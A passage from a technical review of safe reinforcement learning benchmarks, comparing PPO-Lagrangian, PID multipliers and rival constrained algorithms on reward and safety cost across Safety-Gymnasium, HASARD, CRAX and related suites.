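The arms did better at defending an area, where TRPO-Lagrangian kept about 90% of TRPO's reward and removed more than 95% of its cost. The mobile robots struggled with this task. The point robot's reward fell from 71.8 to −12.2, and the ant's from 66.0 to −191.0. An arm may be able to defend from a safe position, whereas a mobile robot has to cross hazards to intercept its targets.

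The group also includes TRPO-FAC, which learns a separate multiplier for each state, as did the network that Bohez and colleagues used on the Minitaur. It raised the ant's reward for reaching goals from 35.0 to 48.3, but the cost doubled from 2.8 to 5.7.

### HASARD and SafeOR-Gym: beyond robot simulators

*HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025) has six tasks built on the engine of the video game Doom. The agent sees only a first-person image of 160 by 120 pixels. In Remedy Rush, it collects health items and incurs a cost for picking up harmful ones. In Collateral Damage, it stands still and fires rockets at moving enemies while trying to spare neutral characters. Each task has three difficulty levels, and some of the harder ones add new rules, such as lights that periodically go out in Remedy Rush.

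Each algorithm trained for 500 million steps with five seeds. PPO-Lagrangian kept its cost close to the limit on most tasks, but its reward was often among the lowest. The PID version usually achieved higher reward and controlled cost better, and Tomilin and colleagues call it arguably the most effective method in the suite. Its cost settled near 5 in the two tasks below. Each cell gives the reward, then the cost.

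| Task and level | PPO-Lagrangian | PID version | P3O |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remedy Rush 1 | 36.37, 5.25 | 38.19, 4.90 | 37.90, 4.78 |
| Remedy Rush 2 | 28.75, 5.72 | 32.92, 5.15 | 31.91, 4.85 |
| Remedy Rush 3 | 8.02, 9.74 | 13.51, 5.14 | 14.29, 4.19 |
| Collateral Damage 1 | 29.09, 5.61 | 43.27, 5.03 | 46.52, 5.97 |
| Collateral Damage 2 | 18.87, 5.61 | 27.23, 5.12 | 27.41, 5.12 |
| Collateral Damage 3 | 12.22, 5.29 | 14.51, 4.97 | 13.57, 4.12 |

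The PID version beat the ordinary multiplier on both reward and cost in all six comparisons. Tomilin and colleagues attribute this to the ordinary multiplier's constant adjustment, which made the cost fluctuate.

Maps of where the agent went in Remedy Rush show how the PID version learned. It first wandered at random, then collected everything it could, incurring a high safety cost. It then became so cautious that it hardly moved, and finally found a safe and rewarding route. An agent that never gets past the cautious phase would stay within its cost limit but earn little reward, as many of the robots in Safety-Gymnasium did.

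*SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam and colleagues, 2025) applies the same kinds of algorithms to operations research problems instead of games and robots. Off-policy Lagrangian methods behaved differently there in training and in evaluation. One possible cause is that an algorithm such as SAC chooses its actions partly at random during training but usually takes its preferred action in evaluation. If so, λ is adjusted to the cost of a different policy from the one being evaluated.

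### CRAX: eight tasks at three levels

*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) runs both the simulation and the learning on a graphics processor, which makes much larger experiments practical. On tasks that exist in both suites, it simulates up to about a million steps per second, compared with at most 20,000 for Safety-Gymnasium. The main evaluation took two weeks on one processor and would have taken nearly a year with Safety-Gymnasium.

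Three of the eight tasks are versions of Goal, Push and Circle for a Point robot. The others are:

- **Velocity:** a humanoid runs without exceeding a speed limit.
- **Height:** a humanoid moves forward under a low ceiling.
- **Lift:** a six-legged spider walks while keeping certain feet off the ground.
- **Pathway:** a two-legged walker steps between hazard zones.
- **Reach:** an arm with two links reaches for targets among hazards.

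Higher levels add obstacles or tighten the rules, for example by lowering the ceiling from 1.30 to 1.00 meters or halving the speed limit. Every algorithm trained for 500 million steps on each task and level, with ten seeds and a cost limit of 25.

The tests on the ANYmal robot also included three of the competing algorithms, P3O, FOCOPS and CRPO. P3O penalizes only cost above the limit, and the CRAX version raises the penalty's weight by 10% when the cost exceeds the limit and lowers it by 10% otherwise. FOCOPS finds the best policy close to the current one for a given cost multiplier, then trains the network to match it. CRPO has no multiplier. It tries to increase reward when the estimated cost is within the limit and to reduce cost otherwise.

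FOCOPS learns its multiplier, and P3O's changing weight acts much like one. If either outperforms PPO-Lagrangian, it therefore improves on only one way of using an adjustable weight on cost, not on the approach in general.

The suite also includes PPOCost, which subtracts the cost from the reward with a fixed weight of 1, and PPOSauté, which lets the agent observe how much of its cost budget remains. The table below counts results over all 24 combinations of task and level. The last column, calculated from the published costs, allows an excess of up to 10%.

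| Algorithm | Highest reward within the limit | Met the limit | Cost of 27.5 or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| PPOCost | 1 | 12 | 12 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 23 | 24 |
| PID version | 1 | 19 | 24 |
| PPOSauté | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| P3O | 8 | 17 | 22 |
| FOCOPS | 6 | 20 | 23 |
| CRPO | 3 | 14 | 21 |

No algorithm was best on every task. Tomilin and colleagues call P3O and FOCOPS the strongest because they most often had the highest reward within the cost limit. PPO-Lagrangian met the limit most reliably and was the only algorithm to meet it on every task at levels 2 and 3. It exceeded the limit once, with a cost of 25.3 on Circle at level 1.

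The PID version exceeded the cost limit in five cases, with costs between 25.2 and 26.5. Few designers would care about excesses this small, though they make it look much less safe than PPO-Lagrangian in the third column. CRPO's misses on Velocity were more serious, with costs of 29.0, 30.0 and 36.3 at the three levels.

The rewards differ more. These are the results at level 2, again with the reward followed by the cost:

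| Task | PPO | PPO-Lagrangian | PID version | P3O | FOCOPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 30.0, 97.3 | 16.7, 7.3 | 25.6, 25.3 | 64.1, 23.4 | 73.3, 24.6 |
| Push | 54.6, 368.1 | 10.9, 24.4 | 7.4, 25.2 | 14.1, 26.3 | 40.5, 24.6 |
| Circle | 127.2, 98.8 | 64.5, 24.2 | 68.9, 26.5 | 60.1, 28.3 | 62.2, 25.1 |
| Velocity | 5966, 1245 | 1594, 13.9 | 1259, 9.0 | 1786, 18.1 | 120, 3.3 |
| Height | 3532, 52.1 | 1703, 5.5 | 1087, 5.4 | 2311, 4.5 | 1244, 6.9 |
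| Lift | 17.0, 59.1 | 4.9, 8.8 | 10.2, 14.7 | 13.6, 14.5 | 0.1, 1.0 |
| Pathway | 10434, 21.8 | 6823, 20.0 | 4186, 13.3 | 7461, 19.2 | 856, 6.8 |
| Reach | 203.6, 74.1 | 66.6, 24.9 | 129.9, 26.1 | 139.3, 24.7 | 177.5, 24.6 |

FOCOPS did well on Goal, Push and Reach but barely learned to walk on Velocity, Lift and Pathway. PPO-Lagrangian failed less severely, but its cost was often well below the limit. On Goal, its final cost was 7.3, while the PID version reached the limit and got 53% more reward. Across levels 2 and 3, PPO-Lagrangian's cost was below 20 in 10 of 16 cases.

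Some wins mean little. P3O won Lift at level 3 with a reward of 0.1, while unconstrained PPO earned 15.6. The Goal results also look inconsistent. From level 1 to level 2, the reward rose by 80% or more for P3O, FOCOPS and PPOSauté but fell for the other five algorithms, although all of them faced the same new obstacles. The two groups may have run on different versions of the task. Without Goal at the two higher levels, P3O would have seven wins and FOCOPS five, still ahead of the other algorithms.

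### Rewards lost without a reason

On Height at level 1, unconstrained PPO reached a return of 5,230 at a cost of 20.2, which was within the limit. λ should therefore have stayed at zero and PPO-Lagrangian should have matched PPO, but its return was 2,793. RCPO had the same problem on Walker2d in 2018, where an early rise in λ may have been the cause. On Height, λ started at zero and PPO-Lagrangian's evaluated cost never exceeded the limit during training. The remaining explanations are differences in the code, chance, and brief violations in single batches, which would mean that λ reacts to noise.

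The fixed penalty sometimes did better too. On Pathway at level 3, PPOCost earned 4,303 at a cost of 8.9, while PPO-Lagrangian earned 2,076 at a cost of 14.8. PPOCost met the limit with a higher reward than PPO-Lagrangian in 5 of the 24 cases. It failed to meet the limit in 12, because it used a weight of 1 for every task, which was too small for tasks such as Push, where its cost reached 418. PPOCost's successes show that PPO-Lagrangian can miss a better policy within the limit, but they don't show that a designer could have guessed the right weight.

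### Violations during training

Tomilin and colleagues also measured the excess cost over whole training runs at level 1. P3O learned faster than both Lagrangian versions on five of the eight tasks, but it had the largest excess on every task except Circle. On Velocity, its average excess was larger than the limit itself. The PID version had less excess than PPO-Lagrangian on every task where either exceeded the limit.

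This supports the claim Stooke and colleagues made for the PID multiplier in 2020. It also means P3O is better suited to training in a simulator, and the PID version to a robot that learns in the physical world.

### How many seeds are enough?

Tomilin and colleagues ran every algorithm with 20 seeds at level 1 to find out how much results vary by chance. They then calculated the 95% confidence interval for smaller numbers of seeds. With two seeds, the interval was about ±90% of the average score. It shrank to ±40% with three seeds and ±22% with five. With ten, it was about ±5% on the easiest tasks but still ±30% on Push, Lift and Pathway.

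A narrow interval can also be misleading. On Push and Reach, the interval was narrower with 3 seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to give similar results.

If other suites are similarly noisy, GUARD's two seeds and Safety-Gymnasium's three are too few to rank algorithms on a single task unless the results are far apart. Patterns across dozens of tasks are more trustworthy, since chance should favor different algorithms on different tasks. CRAX's ten seeds are enough to establish that FOCOPS fails on Pathway, but not to confirm the 9% gap between P3O and PPO-Lagrangian at level 2 of that task.

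### One setting that changed the ranking

For the main CRAX results, Tomilin and colleagues used settings from a PPO implementation tuned for unconstrained walking and running. They later varied one setting at a time on three tasks at level 1, with three seeds and 300 million steps.

The most revealing adjustment was lowering PPO's clipping range from 0.3, the value in the main experiment, to 0.1, which makes the policy change more slowly. The clipping range has nothing to do with cost. FOCOPS doesn't use clipping, so the table gives its reward under standard settings.

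| Task | PPO-Lagrangian, 0.3 | PPO-Lagrangian, 0.1 | FOCOPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 33.9 | 37.2 | 36.8 |
| Push | 25.3 | 81.2 | 50.3 |
| Reach | 38.0 | 108.7 | 112.9 |

With the smaller range, PPO-Lagrangian met the limit on all three tasks and roughly matched or beat FOCOPS. Three seeds can give misleading results on some tasks, including Push, but the PID version and P3O improved there by similar amounts, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance. In a separate test with 500 million steps, FOCOPS also improved when its policy was allowed to change faster, with its reward on Push rising from 52.8 to 71.2.

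The multiplier's settings mattered much less. Raising PPO-Lagrangian's multiplier learning rate from 3 to 30 lowered the reward on Push from 32.1 to 23.7. Cost was even less sensitive to these settings. On Goal and Push, PPO-Lagrangian, the PID version and FOCOPS kept cost within about 1.5 of the limit under all but one of the settings. Reach had a few larger misses, such as a cost of 32.0 for PPO-Lagrangian without a bonus for random actions.

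In CRAX, meeting the limit seems to depend on the learned multiplier, while the reward depends largely on how well the underlying PPO is tuned. A benchmark that uses the same PPO settings for every algorithm favors whichever algorithm those settings suit, even though it looks fair.

### SAC-Lagrangian with 500 million steps

Tomilin and colleagues also compared SAC-Lagrangian with PPO-Lagrangian on four level 1 tasks. SAC-Lagrangian met the cost limit on all four. It earned a reward of 4,988 on Height, compared with 2,719 for PPO-Lagrangian, and slightly more than PPO-Lagrangian on Reach. PPO-Lagrangian earned more on Goal and on a velocity task with an ant. SAC-Lagrangian was too cautious on those two tasks, ending with costs of only 5.4 and 0.4.

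This is a better record than off-policy algorithms had in the CVPO experiments, where they met the limit less well than on-policy ones. Two differences may explain it. The CRAX version updates λ from episode costs instead of the cost critic's predictions. Its replay buffer also holds only the latest million steps from 2,048 copies of the environment. That is about 488 steps per copy, less than half an episode on most tasks, so the stored data are never very old.

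The experiment doesn't test how well off-policy algorithms learn from few steps, which is their appeal. It allowed 500 million steps, so sample efficiency was unnecessary, and SAC-Lagrangian ran at a third of PPO's speed.

### Comparing the suites

The four suites with detailed results differ in almost every part of their design:

| Suite | Tasks | Cost limit | Training | Result for PPO-Lagrangian (TRPO-Lagrangian in GUARD) |
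|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-Gymnasium | 40 navigation, 6 velocity | 25 | 3 seeds | met the limit on 25 and 5 of them; reward from almost nothing to over 80% of PPO's |
| GUARD | 45 combinations of robot, task and hazard | 0 | 2 seeds, 6 or 30 million steps | among the lowest costs; large losses of reward with arms and on Defense |
| HASARD | 6 game tasks at 3 levels, from images | varies by task | 5 seeds, 500 million steps | usually near the limit; often among the lowest rewards |
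| CRAX | 8 tasks at 3 levels | 25 | 10 seeds, 500 million steps | met the limit in 23 of 24 cases; 2 wins |

In all four, the ordinary multiplier controlled cost better than most of its competitors but earned a modest reward. This agrees with the 2019 Safety Gym results. The same trade-off appeared in a shooting game, on a robot arm and with a drone, so it is unlikely to have been caused by Safety Gym's particular tasks.

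Task difficulty explains part of the low reward. In CRAX, PPO-Lagrangian's reward averaged 69% of PPO's at level 1, 41% at level 2 and 24% at level 3. A stricter task leaves less reward to earn safely, so some of this decline is unavoidable. But some of it comes from agents getting stuck in a cautious policy when a better one exists. In HASARD, training the PID version on each level of Remedy Rush in turn, instead of directly on level 3, raised its level 3 reward from 6.65 to 18.82 with no more training steps in total. In CRAX, the same approach helped on Pathway and Height but not on Goal.

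A shortage of training steps is a weaker explanation. PPO-Lagrangian trained for 50 times as many steps in CRAX as on the simpler robots in 2019, and its reward at level 3 was still low. But the step counts exaggerate the difference in training. If CRAX gathers data the way the PPO code it follows does, each round of training uses about 262,000 steps, so a run has about 1,900 rounds, only about six times the 333 in 2019.

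The different simulators probably don't explain the different results either. Tomilin and colleagues trained an ant under a speed limit in CRAX and, using OmniSafe's PPO-Lagrangian, in Safety-Gymnasium. Both agents ended with a reward of about 3,000 and a cost that oscillated around 25.

Tuning is the explanation with the most direct evidence, since one clipping setting tripled PPO-Lagrangian's reward on Push. It may also explain why FOCOPS clearly beat PPO-Lagrangian on several CRAX tasks but not on the easier navigation tasks in Safety-Gymnasium, where each averaged about 35% of PPO's reward. SafePO sets the clipping range to 0.2, and in the CRAX sweep that value raised PPO-Lagrangian's reward on Push to 74.7, well above FOCOPS's. Nobody has repeated the sweep at levels 2 and 3, where PPO-Lagrangian's rewards are lowest.

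PPO-Lagrangian also exceeded its cost limit far more often in Safety-Gymnasium than in CRAX. Noise could explain the smaller violations. With a standard error of about 5.5, as in the earlier example of 30 episodes, a policy exactly at the limit could have a measured cost of 33. Noise could not explain the ant's cost of 64 on Circle. Violations that large probably occurred because the multiplier was still oscillating when training stopped.

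Noise may also explain why the PID multiplier did well in HASARD and CRAX but often missed the limit in Safety-Gymnasium. Its proportional term passes every error in the measured cost directly to λ, while the ordinary update averages errors over many rounds. SafePO measures cost on batches of 20,000 steps, about a thirteenth of the estimated batch size in CRAX, so its measurements should be considerably noisier. Running the PID version in Safety-Gymnasium with larger batches would test this.

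## 2023 to 2026: strong or weak baselines

In the benchmark suites, PPO-Lagrangian met cost limits better than most of its competitors. Changing one PPO setting unrelated to cost tripled its reward on a CRAX task. Papers proposing rival algorithms often describe PPO-Lagrangian as unstable, unsafe or too cautious. The new algorithms may be better, but the researchers may also have run PPO-Lagrangian with poor settings or used a test that required something other than limiting average cost.

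### Three recent rivals

In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) aim for policies that take no unsafe steps. Their algorithm finds the largest cost reduction that TRPO's trust region allows, then requires each update to achieve a fixed share of it, 75% in the main experiments. The update can use the rest of the allowed change to increase reward. CPO, by contrast, ignores reward whenever it can't reach the cost limit in one update.

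Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, keep the usual multiplier and add a term that acts only when the cost is over the limit:

α × (excess cost) / (length of the cost gradient)².

With α = 0.3 and an excess of 10, this adds 0.75 to λ if the gradient has length 2, but only 0.12 if it has length 5. The correction is therefore weaker where a small change in the policy changes the cost a lot.

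*SteinGate* (Chemingui, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compares the costs of recent episodes with a reference distribution that the designer considers safe. It improves reward while the two are close enough and otherwise only reduces cost. The algorithm is built on CPO and never adds reward and cost together.

| Algorithm | Tests | Cost limit | Settings for PPO-Lagrangian | Settings for the new algorithm | Verdict on PPO-Lagrangian |
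|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 7 tasks, 5 seeds, 20M steps | 0 | SafePO defaults | share of 75%, after a light search from 60% to 90% | often poor reward, poor safety or both |
| CSPO | 9 tasks, 5 seeds, 10M steps | 25 | one setting for all tasks | α = 0.3 for navigation, 0.85 for running | slow to correct violations |
| SteinGate | 8 tasks, 6 seeds, 10M steps | 25 on navigation tasks | OmniSafe defaults | one setting for all tasks | stays above the limit |

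These three papers are not a systematic sample, so they can't show how often PPO-Lagrangian loses or how often researchers tune it. In the first two, the new algorithm received some tuning that PPO-Lagrangian did not.

PPO-Lagrangian did better in the CSPO experiments than the paper's conclusion suggests. It met the cost limit on five of the nine tasks, and on three of the others its cost was at most 26.8. On four of the five tasks where PPO-Lagrangian met the limit, CSPO earned only 3% to 12% more reward, and the confidence intervals overlap. On the fifth, Hopper, CSPO earned nearly three times as much.

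The evidence that CSPO recovers faster is stronger. After a violation, CSPO took an average of 2 to 8 epochs of 20,000 steps to bring the cost back within the limit, depending on the task. PPO-Lagrangian took 5 to 26 and was slower on all nine tasks. APPO, an earlier algorithm that has a quadratic penalty but doesn't adjust it to the gradient, took 3 to 5. Most of the gain therefore probably comes from penalizing the current excess directly, as CAL and PPO-EAL also do.

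Belouadah and colleagues also tried four starting values and four learning rates for the multiplier. PPO-Lagrangian was more sensitive to both than CSPO, which is good evidence that PPO-Lagrangian is harder to set up. These tests don't show how the two algorithms compare at their best, because the main results use a single setting for PPO-Lagrangian.

SteinGate's main measure is the share of episodes late in training that stay within the limit, which is stricter than a limit on the average. On PointGoal1, this share was 98.7% for SteinGate and 25.8% for CPO. However, SteinGate earned less reward in its episodes within the limit (9.77) than CPO did in its own (19.21).

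Chemingui and colleagues report PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian results only as learning curves in an appendix, and describe both as remaining above the cost limit. The CSPO experiments also used OmniSafe, 10 million steps and a limit of 25, but their PPO-Lagrangian baseline finished PointGoal with a cost of 22.0. Differences in other settings may explain why the same library gave such different baselines.

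### Why a limit of zero is a different test

With a limit of 25, an episode with 10 unsafe steps can offset one with 40. No such offsetting is possible when the limit is zero, so a single unsafe step in ten thousand episodes puts the policy over the limit.

The multiplier λ can then only rise, as in the ANYmal and GUARD experiments. Wagner and colleagues note that this makes the result depend heavily on λ's initial value. With SafePO's defaults, λ gains about 0.035 at each update, so the algorithm is in effect PPO with a penalty that grows on a fixed schedule. After 100 updates, λ is about 3.5 and reward has 22% of the weight, given the usual division by 1 + λ. After the full 1,000, λ is about 35 and reward has less than 3%.

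When the cost limit is zero, there may also be no multiplier for which the best policy meets it. Suppose the best return at an average cost of C is 12 + 2√C. The policy that maximizes return minus λ times cost then has a cost of 1/λ², which is 0.01 at λ = 10 and never reaches zero. Many theorems about multipliers rule out this case by assuming that some policy has a cost strictly below the limit. Belouadah and colleagues also make this assumption, which fails when the limit is zero.

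Each cell shows the results for a limit of zero: the reward, the cost and the share of episodes without any violation. The first five tasks are at level 2.

| Task | SB-TRPO | PPO-Lagrangian | TRPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car Circle | 7.5, 0.28, 99% | 8.7, 22, 86% | 13, 18, 81% |
| Point Push | 0.43, 8.0, 79% | −0.47, 27, 59% | −0.65, 9.3, 78% |
| Car Push | 0.53, 14, 71% | −0.2, 34, 65% | −0.21, 6.3, 89% |
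| Point Goal | 2.4, 18, 68% | 2.8, 42, 47% | 0.11, 17, 79% |
| Car Goal | 2.1, 18, 66% | 2.6, 54, 45% | 0.29, 16, 75% |
| Hopper | 860, 0.0003, 100% | 890, 2.9, 58% | 160, 2.1, 60% |
| Swimmer | 49, 0.87, 98% | 40, 6.5, 57% | 21, 6.3, 33% |

SB-TRPO was safer than PPO-Lagrangian on every task, though it was still far from zero safety violations on the four Push and Goal tasks. TRPO-Lagrangian was safer than SB-TRPO on three of those four but got almost no reward.

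A weak multiplier can't easily explain PPO-Lagrangian's cost of 54 on Car Goal, because by the end of training λ should have been so large that reward had almost no influence. TRPO-Lagrangian used the same starting value and learning rate for λ, but its cost was 16. The PPO part therefore seems to have failed at reducing cost, and tuning might have fixed this.

Wagner and colleagues also tested four of the baselines, though not PPO-Lagrangian, with a looser limit of 15 on four tasks. They scored each agent by its average reward, counting any episode with a violation as zero. On Point Goal, RCPO's score rose from about 0 to 1.0, while its share of violation-free episodes fell from 85% to 71%. SB-TRPO scored 1.6 with 68% of its episodes violation-free, so the strict limit explains much of the gap between RCPO and SB-TRPO on this task. On Swimmer, RCPO had no violation-free episodes left under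 the looser limit.

One objection to training with a positive limit on violations is that it turns part of the problem into a setting to tune, and that no number of catastrophic failures is acceptable. This is a good reason to judge every policy by its violation-free episodes, but not to train every baseline with a limit of zero. A researcher could train PPO-Lagrangian with limits of 0, 5 and 15 and report the best result by that standard, just as Wagner and colleagues tried several values for SB-TRPO's setting.

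### The same algorithm in different code

Ji and colleagues checked their SafePO library by running several algorithms in both SafePO and older code. They used ten tasks, a cost limit of 25 and three seeds. For PPO-Lagrangian, the older code was OpenAI's Safety Starter Agents. Each cell gives the reward as a share of unconstrained PPO's, then the cost as a multiple of the limit.

| Task | SafePO | Safety Starter Agents |
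|---|---|---|
| CarButton1 | 0.01, 0.47 | 0.02, 0.67 |
| CarGoal1 | 0.43, 0.39 | 0.52, 0.52 |
| PointButton1 | 0.22, 1.32 | 0.17, 0.96 |
| PointGoal1 | 0.47, 1.50 | 0.66, 0.77 |
| Ant velocity | 0.54, 0.22 | 0.31, 0.61 |
| HalfCheetah velocity | 0.44, 0.04 | 0.30, 0.93 |
| Hopper velocity | 0.58, 0.89 | 0.29, 1.20 |
| Humanoid velocity | 0.72, 0.76 | 0.07, 0.09 |
| Swimmer velocity | 0.57, 1.11 | 0.38, 1.18 |
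| Walker2d velocity | 0.44, 0.20 | 0.47, 0.81 |

Ji and colleagues summarize each version by dividing its average reward by its average cost. By this measure, SafePO looks much better than the older code overall (0.64 versus 0.41) but worse on the four navigation tasks alone (0.31 versus 0.47). The older code also met the limit on eight of the ten tasks, compared with seven for SafePO.

The ratio is a poor measure for constrained problems because it improves when an agent's cost falls further below the limit, which the problem doesn't require. Both versions met the limit on HalfCheetah, but SafePO's cost was so low that it greatly improves the average. The rewards are more informative. On Humanoid, SafePO's version earned ten times as much reward as the older one, and chance is unlikely to explain that gap, even with only three seeds.

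A researcher testing a new algorithm on PointGoal1 could therefore have compared it with either of two baselines called PPO-Lagrangian, one with a cost of 37.5 and 47% of PPO's reward, and the other with a cost of about 19 and 66% of PPO's reward.

Results for the other algorithms also depend on the implementation. By the same ratio, CPO scored 0.56 in SafePO, 0.27 in OpenAI's Safety Starter Agents and 0.17 in a third library. On the four navigation tasks, its average cost was 52% over the limit in SafePO and 179% over in Safety Starter Agents. Some of CPO's poor reputation since 2019 may therefore come from the code rather than the method.

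### Return-cost frontiers

Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) ran the most thorough test of the Lagrange multiplier λ in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They first measured the reward PPO can achieve at each level of cost, then compared three ways of setting λ. The study covers eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks and 2,480 training runs of 35 million steps each.

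Most of the runs used a fixed λ. For each task, the researchers tried 25 values from 0.1 to 10, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, with ten seeds each. For each value, they averaged return and cost over the last 5% of training. The 25 resulting points estimate the Pareto frontier, the curve of policies whose return can't rise without a higher cost.

The slope of this curve is the return the agent gains for each extra unit of allowed cost. On PointCircle1, the curve is steep up to a cost of about 20 and then nearly flat, so halving the cost limit reduces return a lot if the limit is 20 but only a little if it is 100. PointButton1's curve is nearly straight. Hopper's is steep up to about 25, flatter up to about 300, and steep again beyond that.

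In theory, the right multiplier equals the slope at the limit, as in the two-policy example. But Spoor and colleagues rescale the cost gradient to match the length of the reward gradient, as the 2020 PID paper did, so their λ values don't equal slopes and apply only to code with the same rescaling.

They also conclude that velocity tasks are more restrictive than navigation tasks because their slopes are steeper. This comparison is doubtful, since slopes are informative within a task but not between tasks with different units. Multiplying every reward by ten, for example, would make any slope ten times steeper.

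An ideal frontier would never become steeper again after flattening out. If one policy has a cost of 25 and another has a cost of 500, choosing randomly between them each episode can achieve any average cost in between, with an average return on the straight line joining them. The best possible return can't be below that line. Unless smoothing or noise produced the shape of Hopper's curve, better policies must exist at the costs covered by its flat middle section. The frontiers therefore show what PPO achieved, not the most that any algorithm could achieve.

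A single limit tests only one point on such a curve, so Spoor and colleagues recommend at least two limits per task, one on a steep section and one on a flatter section. None of their recommended limits is the usual 25. They recommend 20 and 150 for PointCircle1, 15 and 40 for PointGoal1, 50 and 150 for PointButton1, 10 and 50 for PointPush1, and 5 and 400 for the four running robots, with 200 as well for Hopper.

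### Fixed, gradient and PID multipliers

The remaining 480 runs compared a fixed λ, the ordinary dual update (a gradient step on λ) and the PID multiplier. The fixed λ was the value, estimated from the frontier runs, at which the cost would equal the limit. The cost limits were 10 and 25 for the navigation tasks and 25 and 400 for the velocity tasks. Each cell gives the return, then the cost, averaged over ten seeds.

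| Task, limit | Fixed λ | Gradient update | PID | Best within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointCircle1, 10 | 43.4, 3.9 | 42.4, 9.6 | 41.3, 4.1 | fixed |
| PointCircle1, 25 | 45.2, 4.8 | 41.8, 19.9 | 46.1, 23.4 | PID |
| PointGoal1, 10 | 5.8, 8.5 | 6.6, 9.1 | 22.3, 27.5 | gradient |
| PointGoal1, 25 | 23.8, 25.5 | 22.8, 25.5 | 24.7, 30.8 | none |
| PointButton1, 10 | 0.3, 11.4 | 0.5, 7.8 | 3.8, 15.6 | gradient |
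| PointButton1, 25 | 3.8, 14.1 | 5.6, 26.7 | 5.4, 24.9 | PID |
| PointPush1, 10 | 0.9, 11.9 | 0.6, 8.9 | 2.0, 10.7 | gradient |
| PointPush1, 25 | 5.0, 28.1 | 4.4, 25.4 | 5.5, 20.4 | PID |
| Hopper, 25 | 1292, 6.3 | 1683, 24.5 | 1444, 26.6 | gradient |
| Hopper, 400 | 1980, 429 | 1683, 358 | 1713, 347 | PID |
| Walker2d, 25 | 2669, 3.0 | 3128, 22.6 | 3132, 29.8 | gradient |
| Walker2d, 400 | 4334, 410 | 3400, 382 | 4089, 418 | gradient |
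| HalfCheetah, 25 | 2862, 4.8 | 2746, 22.3 | 2965, 16.8 | PID |
| HalfCheetah, 400 | 4089, 284 | 2940, 315 | 3366, 387 | fixed |
| Ant, 25 | −2602, 0.5 | 3387, 27.8 | 3332, 18.6 | PID |
| Ant, 400 | 4023, 506 | 2727, 323 | 2204, 377 | gradient |

The gradient update was best in seven of the 16 settings, PID in six and the fixed λ in two. In the remaining setting, PointGoal1 with a limit of 25, all three methods exceeded the limit. The best method changed with the limit on seven of the eight tasks, counting PointGoal1.

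The number of wins depends heavily on the strict cutoff. If costs up to 10% over the limit count as meeting it, the gradient update wins six settings and the other two methods win five each. The methods differ more clearly in how many limits they met, with 12 of 16 for the gradient update and nine for each of the other two. In CRAX, too, the ordinary update met the limit more often than PID.

The fixed λ did less well than its "optimal" label suggests. On PointCircle1 with a limit of 25, its cost was only 4.8. At the limit of 400, its cost also varied much more between seeds, with standard deviations of 199 to 428, compared with 35 to 191 for the gradient update and 25 to 132 for PID. In the two-policy example, a λ near the tie leaves the choice of policy to chance, and something similar may have happened here. A learned multiplier adjusts during each run, so it can bring the cost closer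 to the limit even when different seeds need different values.

The Ant results show another kind of failure, in which returns fell when the cost limit was loosened from 25 to 400. The gradient update's return fell from 3,387 to 2,727 and PID's from 3,332 to 2,204, with a standard deviation of 4,392 for PID at the looser limit. Every policy that meets a limit of 25 also meets a limit of 400, so loosening the limit can't reduce the best possible return. At least one PID run must have gone badly wrong, for reasons that the cost limit alone doesn't explain.

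The study is weaker as a test of PID because it used only one setting, with K_P and K_I at 0.0001 and K_D at zero. SafePO's default K_P is 0.1, a thousand times larger. At the study's setting, an excess cost of 10 adds only 0.001 to λ through the proportional term and another 0.001 per update through the accumulated sum. The gradient update moves λ by about 0.035 each time if it uses Adam, as it does in SafePO. On the navigation tasks, the experiment therefore mainly compared a slow PID multiplier with a fast gradient-based one.

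Spoor and colleagues ran their full set of tests only on PPO. They also trained SAC on PointCircle1 with 15 fixed values of λ and five seeds. SAC's frontier had a different shape from PPO's, and PPO achieved a better trade-off. They call this result preliminary, and it does not cover learned multipliers in SAC.

### Checking rivals against the frontier

A frontier can help explain why a competing algorithm outperforms PPO. The multiplier λ determines where on the curve an agent ends up, while the rest of the algorithm determines how high the curve is. PPO with a different λ could therefore have matched a result that lies on its frontier, but changing λ alone would not be enough to match a result above it.

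On PointGoal1, the gradient update had a return of 6.6 at a cost of 9.1 and a return of 22.8 at a cost of 25.5. On a straight line between these points, SteinGate's return of 9.77 corresponds to a cost of about 12, so SteinGate did better than PPO-Lagrangian only if its average cost was below that. This comparison is crude because the frontier may be curved and SteinGate had less than a third as much training.

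CSPO's large lead on Hopper looks much less impressive when compared with the results in the multiplier study. In the table below, every result uses a cost limit of 25, and each cell gives the return, then the cost.

| Task | CSPO | PPO-Lagrangian in the CSPO experiments | PPO-Lagrangian in the multiplier study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1692, 7.1 | 607, 22.6 | 1683, 24.5 |
| HalfCheetah | 2008, 15.5 | 1841, 24.6 | 2746, 22.3 |
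| Ant | 3232, 24.5 | 3134, 24.3 | 3387, 27.8 |

On Hopper, PPO-Lagrangian earned almost as much in the multiplier study as CSPO did in its own paper, and on HalfCheetah it earned 37% more. PPO-Lagrangian had 3.5 times as many steps, and CSPO might also have improved with more, so the results don't prove that PPO-Lagrangian is as good as CSPO. But they show that PPO-Lagrangian can earn a return far above 607 on Hopper.

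The two versions differed in more than training time, and the one in the SB-TRPO experiments differed again:

| Setting | SB-TRPO experiments | CSPO experiments | Multiplier study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library | SafePO | OmniSafe | OmniSafe |
| Units in each of two hidden layers | 64 | 64 | 512 |
| Minibatch size | 64 | 512 | 1,024 |
| Passes over each batch | up to 40 | up to 10 | up to 20 |
| Initial λ | 0.001 | 0.001 | 1 |
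| Cost gradient rescaled | not listed | not listed | yes |

All three versions collected 20,000 steps per batch. If each pass covers the whole batch, the SB-TRPO version could take about 12,500 gradient steps before collecting new data, and the other two could take about 400. Early stopping usually reduces these numbers, but the three papers still tested very different algorithms under the same name.

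### PPO-Lagrangian as an upper reference

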